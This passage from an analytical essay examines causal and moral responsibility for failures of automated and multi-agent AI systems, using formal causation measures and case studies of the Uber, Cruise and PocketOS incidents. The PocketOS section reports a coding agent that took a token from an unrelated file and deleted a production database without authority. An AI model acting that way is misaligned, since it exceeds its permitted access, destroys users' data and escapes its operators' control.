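The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a more formal definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it for lawyers and philosophers. An investigator begins with a model, which lists the variables that matter and the equations connecting them. For the server, three variables record whether each agent ran, and one equation makes the server crash if at least two did. The investigator then tests agent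 A:

1. Check that A ran and that the server crashed.
2. Look for a change to the other variables that would make A decisive. If B had not run, the load would have been 120 with A and 60 without it.
3. Check that A is still enough for a crash after that change, even if some of the other variables go back to their actual values. With B off, A and C crash the server, and with B back on it crashes too.
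4. Check that the proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "A ran and it was Tuesday" would count.

A passes, and so do B and C.

The third step deals with cases where one cause takes effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw would have been decisive if Suzy had not thrown, so it passes the second step. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives despite Billy's throw, so his throw fails the third step.

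Software agents can race each other in the same way. Suppose two agents told to tidy a disk both try to delete a customer's only copy of a file, and one succeeds a second before the other tries. An investigator with accurate timestamps can name the agent that deleted it. A model that records only that both agents tried would count both as causes.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), under which the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. With capacity 100, A is not a cause, because it makes no difference while B and C are running. Instead, each pair of agents is a cause, since switching off both would have cut the load to 60, and each agent is part of a cause. With capacity 150, every agent is a cause by itself. Under the stricter version, unlike the older one, the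 results for the two servers therefore differ.

The versions can also differ on who contributed at all. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the stricter definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older one, the smaller polluter is also a cause, but only if the larger could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kg. It seems strange for liability to depend on that. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

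The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of definition. Only something the investigator has included as a changeable variable can be a cause. If the model treats the server's capacity and safeguards as fixed, the operator cannot be a cause of the crash. If the model instead includes a variable for whether the operator capped the total load, the missing cap is a but-for cause, because a cap would have prevented the crash whatever the agents did. The agents' owners would prefer the second model. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people then have to argue openly about which model describes the world better. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can use the definition to avoid that argument.

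Halpern also restricts the definition to models without feedback, which seems to rule out the booksellers. An investigator can usually avoid this problem by treating each day's price as a separate variable, so that Monday's price affects Tuesday's but not the reverse.

### Degrees of responsibility and shares of the bill

Counting all three agents as causes does not show how much each mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

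With a server capacity of 100, we have to switch off one other agent to make A decisive, so *k* is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. With a capacity of 150, A is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. The degree falls as the number of agents grows. If ten such agents had run on the smaller server, we would have to switch off eight others to make A decisive, and its degree would be 1/9.

The three agents' degrees add up to 1.5 on the smaller server and 3 on the larger one, so a judge could not use them directly as shares of a repair bill.

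The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide responsibility for the crash among the agents. If the agents start one after another, each agent's share is the fraction of possible starting orders in which it takes the load over capacity. Three agents can start in six orders. With capacity 100, the agent that starts second always causes the crash, and each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. With capacity 150, the agent that starts last causes the crash, and each share is again 1/3.

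| Measure | Capacity 100 | Capacity 150 | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No agent is a cause | Every agent is a cause | Finding a single change that would have prevented the crash |
| Halpern–Pearl, older version | Every agent is a cause | Every agent is a cause | Finding contributors that the but-for test misses |
| Halpern–Pearl, stricter version | Each pair is a cause | Every agent is a cause | Separating joint causes from individual ones |
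| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | Judging how close each agent came to being decisive |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Dividing a cost so that the shares add up to 1 |

The Shapley shares are equal here only because the loads are equal. Suppose one agent adds 90 and the other two add 30 each, with capacity 100. The large agent takes the load over capacity whenever it starts second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 2/3. Each small agent has a share of 1/6. Dividing the bill by load would instead give 60%, 20% and 20%. The large agent's owner would prefer that division, and there is no mathematical proof that it is wrong.

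Calculating the Shapley value also requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of agents, which is as impractical for a large group as testing every combination of components. Investigators can instead sample the orders in which agents are added, but if the agents are language models, each combination may need many replay tests.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, apply similar ideas to robots moving among pedestrians. They simulate people and robots on a grid and count how many moves each one leaves open to the others. When two of them block the same moves by a third, removing only one restores none of those moves, so a measure for individuals gives both a score of zero. Removing both restores the moves, so George and colleagues also calculate scores for groups. Their method could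 identify two robots that had together trapped a pedestrian at the kerb.

They calculate the scores by comparing what each individual did with staying still. A court in a negligence case would compare it with what a careful person would have done, which can change the answer. Suppose the server's capacity is 150 and each owner should have capped its job at 50. If only A's owner had done so, the load would have been 170 and the server would still have crashed. It would have survived only if all three owners had capped their jobs. Each agent was therefore a but-for cause of the crash, but no single owner's failure to set a cap was. Each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because the other two owners would have had to cap their jobs before it became decisive.

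None of the measures in the table depends on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. They note that a court may care more about what the person should have believed. Suppose A's owner should have expected an 80% chance that no other agent would start at the same moment, a 15% chance that one would, and a 5% chance that two would. With capacity 100, A's degree of responsibility in those situations is 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively. The degree of blame is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2, or 0.175.

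Degree of blame usefully connects causation with foreseeability, but it doesn't establish fault. An owner whose agent was performing urgent medical work would have the same degree of blame as one whose agent was sending spam. Chockler and Halpern accept that their definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

A civil court may not need to know what fraction of the harm each party caused. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) contrast the general rule, under which a claimant who shows that causation is more likely than not recovers full damages, with comparative responsibility, which divides damages by contribution. A Shapley share could inform the division under comparative responsibility but is of little use under the general rule.

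### How well tools find the agent that went wrong

Even with a log of what each agent did, it can take hours to find out which agent in a team of language-model agents made the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this work. They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked three experts to mark the agent and the step responsible in each of 184 cases. The experts spent about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

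Language models then read the logs and tried to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. For a hand-built team of five agents, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that finding the agent is easier partly because each agent acts many times, so a tool can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

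Zhang and colleagues' tests included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. Current models may do much better, but researchers were still working on the same weaknesses in 2026. *DCFA* (2026) attributes shallow answers and poor performance on long logs to methods that rely heavily on a model's own reasoning, and proposes tracing which steps depend on which. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should obey and then checks each step against them.

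Researchers disagree over what counts as the right answer, and better models will not resolve this. Zhang and colleagues look for a decisive error, which is a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point after which no continuation could have succeeded.

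These definitions can pick out different agents. Suppose a search agent misreads a travel date at step 3, a checking agent overlooks the mistake at step 6, and a booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket at step 9. The decisive error is at step 3, but failure becomes inevitable only at step 9, because until then another agent could have caught the mistake. If a different firm supplied each agent, the search firm would prefer the second definition and the booking firm the first.

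The decisive-error test also works poorly when a failure is overdetermined. Suppose our three agents start their jobs one after another on the smaller server. Correcting any one of them still leaves a load of 120, so no step is decisive if the others carry on as before. But Zhang and colleagues' definition also corrects later actions. A literal reading therefore makes the first two agents' steps decisive, and the rule of choosing the earliest assigns responsibility to whichever agent happened to start first. An engineer may find that agent a convenient place to begin repairs, but starting first is a poor reason to make its owner pay.

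Attributing a failure to one agent can also overlook problems in how the agents worked together. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites MAST, an analysis of more than 1,600 logs, which found that poor coordination and flawed system design were as harmful as individual models' errors. If one developer built the whole system, that developer is the likely defendant whichever agent made the mistake.

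### The problem of many hands

People in large organisations had trouble dividing responsibility long before they used software agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson held that officials are responsible if their own acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively.

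Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write programs, often using modules that others wrote for other purposes, and companies sell the programs to customers who use them in their own ways. A harmful failure may therefore not be the work of any one person.

Many hands and overdetermination are separate difficulties. The server case is one of overdetermination, because no agent was decisive, even though we know exactly what each one did. The problem of many hands arises in a ministry or a software company, where each person may have been decisive but have known only a small part of the plan. Thompson's ignorance condition then excuses many of them, unless they should have found out more.

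Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when an agent is assembled from several suppliers' parts, whoever accepts an output is responsible for acting on it, because they could have refused it. Under this rule, an agent's owner is responsible for following a language model's bad advice, and a customer is responsible for relying on the agent. Burgess still expects that investigators will rarely find a single culprit.

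The rule works best for a chain, where it is clear who the recipient is. It is less helpful for a loop such as the booksellers', where each seller received the other's price. It also seems harsh on a customer who has no practical way to check what the agent supplies.

### Responsibility voids and diffusion

Other researchers have tried to determine when a group's rules leave nobody responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They call it a responsibility gap, or void, when no agent meets that condition for a bad outcome, and diffusion when several do.

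The two servers illustrate both. With capacity 100, A could not have guaranteed the server's safety by staying off, because B and C might both run. The same is true of B and C, so there is a responsibility void. With capacity 150, any agent could have guaranteed safety by staying off, so all three are responsible, and each owner can blame the other two.

Having agents act in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, sometimes removes a responsibility void. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team that must present a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. If Ann, Bob and Charles choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

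Taking turns does not help on the smaller server when all three agents run. A can't stop the other two, B can't stop C, and by the time C decides, A and B have already overloaded the server. A scheduler that sees all the requests before any job starts and can refuse them could always prevent a crash, so there would be no void. That may be a good reason to give one participant the final say, and to make sure that an identifiable person or firm answers for that participant.

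In a large organisation, checking every possible combination of decisions could be impractical. Jiang and Naumov prove that, for rules written as logical formulas, checking for voids belongs to an even harder class of problems than checking for diffusion. Yet checking that the rules avoid both is, by their classification, no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

The number of responsibility voids depends heavily on the definition used. Jiang and Naumov describe a state where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so by their definition neither is responsible for the death. They acknowledge that one could instead hold both responsible, since each took an action that guaranteed the death. Similarly, the older Halpern–Pearl definition counts all three agents as causes of the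 crash on the smaller server. A void in Jiang and Naumov's sense shows that nobody could have prevented the harm alone, but it doesn't establish that nobody should answer for it.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim. They argue that, once the agents in certain loops are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can satisfy four conditions:

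- **Attributability:** a participant can have a share only if its own action changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** its share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given what it did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a negligible share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that comes from its own policy by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor could not infer. Λ is the smallest such product in the loop. They argue that no participant can foresee some outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ, so nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* participants, their shares total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 100%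 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon.

For a loop of one person and two agents, the threshold is 2/3. In one of the paper's examples, a trading system with a loop of that size has a Λ of 0.70. Each participant can take at most 30%, so the three together can take 90%, leaving 10% that nobody can take. Simulations of 3,000 artificial systems matched the theorem, but the paper notes that they test only whether the model is consistent.

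The argument depends on a limit on foresight that seems doubtful. As with the delivery robot's failure rate, people may know that the loop ends badly nine times in ten without being able to predict what an agent will do next.

A real organisation could also reject the foreseeability bound. Suppose a careless driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does. The bound limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 1%, so completeness fails even without any AI or any loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this in their argument that responsibility can be divided below the threshold, but only by also assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1. Under negligence law, a person who should have guarded against a small risk can be liable for all of the harm.

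The attributability condition is a problem on our smaller server, again without a person in a loop. If all three agents were certain to run, no single agent changed the probability of a crash, so none can have a share. Yet all three are causes under the NESS test, on which Tibebu and Shemtaga partly base the condition. An organisation could keep the NESS test and drop their formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility would disappear if the condition required only that the group as a whole affected the outcome.

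Completeness is also open to dispute. If an organisation requires only half of the responsibility to be assigned, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard any unassigned part as a failure of governance. But a hospital might reasonably treat part of a bad outcome as an accident, compensate the patient and blame nobody for that part.

Organisations can also change the system so that the theorem does not apply. They could stop agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same round of decisions, which would break the loop, or make the agents' beliefs easier for supervisors to infer. Tibebu and Shemtaga write that transparency cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but transparency lowers autonomy as they measure it, so it may still bring a system below the threshold.

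The theorem does not cover every loop that people worry about. It requires feedback that settles down, but the booksellers' prices kept climbing, and no person took part in that loop while it ran. The threshold also rises with the number of participants, to 0.9 for a loop of ten, because more of them can each take a small share. This implies that adding participants makes responsibility easier to assign, which Thompson would probably have doubted.

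Most firms will probably find it easiest to reject the assumption that only participants in the loop can be responsible for what it produces. The theorem concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, and takes the connections between participants as given. In practice, someone decided to connect the agents, and someone can usually disconnect them. A firm can name that person before the system starts and give them the authority to shut it down.

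## Telling the three challenges apart in a real failure

The delivery robot's three accidents each involved a single challenge because they were thought experiments. A real failure often involves several, and an investigator won't know at the start which ones. These four questions help to sort them out:

1. Did every part meet its specification?
2. Was the situation inside the declared operating conditions and the test data?
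3. Does the failure recur when one part runs alone on the logged input?
4. Can anyone say why that input gave that output?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. Investigators can usually answer the first two from documents, while the third requires a replay test on each part and the fourth may have no answer.

"Parts" should include people, such as a safety driver. If a sensor was broken, or code did not meet its specification, the failure is an ordinary fault of a kind courts have long handled. A learned model is harder to judge because no specification lists the right output for every image. Investigators can only check whether the model was as accurate as its maker had promised.

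Investigators need to check separately whether the situation fell within the system's declared operating conditions and whether the test data covered it. The maker is in the weakest position when the situation fell within those conditions but was never tested, because the maker declared the system fit for a situation it had not tried.

A part with no randomness will always repeat what it did when investigators run it alone, so they have to ask whether its output was wrong for the job it was meant to do. The delivery robot's yielding rule, replayed alone, moves the robot to its right, which is a good way to yield.

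| Parts met their specifications | Inside conditions and tests | One part fails alone | Anyone can explain it | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Usually | Usually | An ordinary fault |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | An unforeseen situation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Emergent behaviour |
| Yes, on average | Yes | Yes | No | Opacity |

The answers stay ambiguous if the maker kept no record of what it tested, or if the model's outputs are partly random and the failure recurs in only some replays. Different parts of one accident can also fit different rows.

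### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American transport accidents and does not assign blame.) The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on, but its label for her kept changing:

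| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
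| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It also predicted movement partly from the goal it assigned to each type of object. Vehicles and bicycles were assigned the goal of travelling along their lane, but an object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have covered about six metres in the 4.4 seconds after the first detection, but the software kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing.

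The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. To predict that one would cross, it had to rely on the person's movements, and it could do so only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to react during that second, but the car gave no warning when it began. When the second ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

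Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent it.

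### Which challenges were present in Tempe

Most of the car did what Uber had designed it to do. The software reported no sensor or system failure, and Uber had chosen to include the delay and disable Volvo's brakes. Vasquez, the operator, broke Uber's rule against using a phone, but the crash was more than an ordinary case of a careless driver. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors.

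The situation was within the declared operating conditions. Uber allowed tests on that route at night and at up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. The company could have pointed out that this stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, but that only bears on how likely an accident was. Uber could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a pedestrian crossing there.

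Replaying the sensor data through the labelling software alone would presumably produce the same wrong labels. But a wrong label need not be fatal, since a car should avoid bicycles as well as pedestrians. The labels did so much harm because another part of the software discarded Herzberg's past positions each time her label changed. The delay in braking then left the car dependent on an attentive operator, and Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier.

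So the crash did come partly from interaction, but that was a poor excuse for Uber because one company had designed all of these parts. An engineer who read the rules about labels and past positions together could have worked out that an object with an unstable label would seldom have a reliable predicted path.

The NTSB did not fully explain why the labels changed. In one passage it says the software failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian because the design made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. In another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither explains why the software changed the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle". That change may well have been opaque, but a claimant could have made a case without explaining it. The logs recorded every label, and a developer should expect an unfinished system to mislabel things, so it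 was more useful to ask why a wrong label could lead to a death.

### Testing what would have saved Herzberg

Two tests give evidence about factual cause. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result probably overstates how well its system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene with a real car and a dummy, and that car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

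Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, and the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had made several changes to the software by then, which included allowing for people crossing anywhere and keeping an object's past positions when its label changed. The simulation suggests that the changes together would have saved Herzberg, but it can't show which of them were needed.

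The one-second delay may have mattered less than it seems, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Without the delay, but with that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With no delay and the fourfold higher limit that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. A claimant who complained only about the delay would therefore have had a weaker case than one who complained about both the delay and the limit.

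### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil court examined its design choices in their claim. Had the claim gone to trial, lawyers could not have relied on the NTSB's report, because federal law excludes such reports from claims for damages.

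Opacity does not explain why Uber escaped prosecution, since much of the evidence about the company was easy to read. Between April 2017 and February 2018, for example, Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule, but it still rarely checked the videos from inside its cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. The problem of many hands is a more likely explanation, because Vasquez's conduct was on video, while the decisions about braking, labels and staffing could have involved many people.

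### Cruise's pedestrian accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Luu's notes on the company's investigation describe how the car stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

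Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. In a summary of the findings, Cruise said that its car had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. When the car then hit her too, its software wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Carrier Management (2024) mentions another error, a failure to detect where the woman was.

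This looks more like a chain of ordinary faults than emergent behaviour. If engineers replayed the logged data through the collision classifier alone, it would presumably misclassify the collision as a side impact again, which is a failure at its own task. The rule for pulling over then worked as its designers intended, but on the wrong information.

Cruise said the map error was not a leading cause of the movement. However, the but-for test doesn't rank causes. Engineers could rerun the log with the map corrected, and if the car then stayed where it was, the map error was a factual cause too.

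Pedestrians are rarely thrown into a car's path from another lane, and Cruise did not say in its summary whether its tests had included a person trapped under a car. Even without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash, its designers could have written a general rule that a car which may have hit somebody must not move until a person has checked. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall the following month, so some improvement was feasible.

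Outsiders still can't tell why the software misread the impact. The reason may be secrecy rather than opacity, because Cruise removed confidential business information from Exponent's report before publishing it. Who paid for the wider investigation is also a reason for caution. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm in charge, represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

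Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise had told regulators. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. In those initial briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

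California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this failure to disclose. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives. In November 2024 federal prosecutors announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report about the crash and would pay a $500,000 fine. These penalties depended on what people knew and said, so none of the three challenges made them difficult to impose.

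Doctors would have to work out which of the woman's injuries came from the Nissan, which from the Cruise car's first impact and which from the dragging, because engineers could not determine this from the software.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers depended on.

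*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

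Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had used an older API route, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that route.

Railway's system met its specification, because it received a valid token and carried out the command. It is less clear whether the agent met its own. The rule it later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent did not literally break the rule, but most people would say it went against the rule's obvious purpose. Instructions in ordinary English will often leave this kind of doubt about whether a part met its specification.

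The situation was familiar, since mismatched credentials are common and Crane lists earlier times Cursor's agents deleted people's files, including one in December 2025. Those incidents make it harder for Cursor to call this deletion unforeseeable, but they also gave PocketOS a reason to be careful about where it kept its tokens.

Investigators could rerun the task many times against a simulated copy of Railway to find out how often the agent would try to delete the volume. They should also vary how Railway handles the deletion. With the 48-hour delay, the same command would probably have caused a short interruption instead of days of disruption. Both the agent's choice and the immediate deletion were therefore likely factual causes of the longer disruption.

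The token is a more doubtful cause. PocketOS had created it to manage website addresses, and Crane complains that Railway's tokens gave access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The Daily WTF points out that even the narrowest kind allowed any action within one environment, including deleting its volumes. If PocketOS needed a token for its production addresses, a narrower one would not have saved the database.

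Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is a hypothesis, like others that models write, although Crane calls it a confession. Investigators could test it by rerunning the task with a note that the volume holds production data. If the agent still deleted the volume in most reruns, the mistaken guess probably didn't lead to the original deletion.

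Early accounts can also be wrong about simpler matters. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that the older route had made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway kept other copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Both Crane and Abdelwahab had a commercial interest in how people saw the incident, so an investigator would also want the logs.

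### How one challenge hides another

Opacity can hide the fact that an input was unfamiliar. Engineers who can't follow how a model handled a picture may not notice that the picture was unlike anything in the training data, especially if the scene looks normal to them. Suppose the woman in the ordinary coat was walking on wet pavement in low sun. People cope with the glare easily, so the robot's failure on a clear afternoon looks inexplicable.

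Investigators can check whether glare contributed to a failure by comparing failure rates. If the model misses 2% of pedestrians on wet pavement in low sun and 0.1% elsewhere, the glare probably mattered, and the dispute is then about whether the maker should have tested for it. If the model misses 0.1% in both conditions, the glare was probably a coincidence, and the failure remains unexplained.

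An interaction between components can look like a fault in one model, because people tend to blame the part whose output looks most clearly wrong. In Tempe that was the labelling software. To check for an interaction, engineers could replay the crash once with steady labels and once with the original labels but a continuous record of Herzberg's positions. If each change prevented the crash on its own, the unsteady labels and the discarding of her earlier positions were both but-for causes, and calling the labelling software the only fault would be misleading.

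One part of a system can also create an unfamiliar situation for another. Imagine that a car's planning model learned to drive from recordings in which every object kept the same label. An update to the vision system then makes labels change from one frame to the next. The street looks the same, but the planning model now receives inputs that were absent from its training. Engineers who replay the logged inputs through the planning model alone will find that it drives badly and may attribute this to opacity. They would do better to check whether each part's inputs were familiar, as well as whether the street was.

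Human operators who correct a system's mistakes can hide all three challenges. Whenever an attentive Uber operator braked for someone crossing outside a crosswalk, nobody got hurt, and the company had less reason to notice that its software didn't account for such pedestrians. A company that counts only accidents will miss these warnings, so investigators should also ask for records of human takeovers.

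### Disputes that remain after the diagnosis

Identifying the challenge does not settle how much care was reasonable. Uber built in the braking delay because a car that brakes hard for a false alarm may cause a crash behind it. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents on its records before Tempe. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, but criticised Uber for combining it with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only soften an impact. Uber could also have tested at lower speeds, and it limited its cars to 25 mph when it returned to public roads. Someone still has to weigh the drawbacks of testing at lower speeds against the risk to pedestrians.

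The diagnosis also doesn't show whose knowledge counts in assigning responsibility. Uber's trainers prepared operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software designers didn't account for them. It seems fair to treat the company as having known, since it employed both groups. An individual designer who had never heard about the training might have a better moral excuse than the company.

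The parties may also disagree about where the system ends, as with the two yielding robots. To PocketOS, Railway's immediate deletion was an unexpected feature of the surroundings. To Railway, the unexpected part was that a customer's agent went looking for tokens. Abdelwahab writes that Railway had designed its platform for engineers. But Railway would have trouble arguing that it could not have expected agents to send it commands, because, according to Crane, it had advertised a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion.

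## Whether the three challenges leave no one to blame

In the Uber, Cruise and PocketOS cases, investigators could name people who might have been more careful. The argument for a responsibility gap concerns harder cases, in which a learning machine injures someone even though nobody did anything obviously wrong. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to face harms for which no person is responsible.

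### The argument in premises

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce Matthias's argument to two premises and a conclusion. It is easier to test with its assumptions written out:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict it well enough.
2. The person must also have had enough control over it.
3. Nobody can adequately predict some of the things that learning machines do.
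4. Nobody has adequate control over those things either.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
6. Someone ought to be responsible for the resulting harm.

The first five premises imply that nobody is responsible, and the sixth makes this a responsibility gap. Without the sixth, the harm might just be bad luck, like a healthy tree falling on a passer-by.

Opacity supports premise 3, because people who can't follow how a model works will often fail to predict its next mistake. Unforeseen situations support it too, since designers can't predict what a machine will do in surroundings they never considered. Emergent behaviour also supports premise 4, because each maker controls only its own part. None of the three challenges supports premises 1 and 2, which are about what responsibility requires, and the main reply to Matthias targets those two premises.

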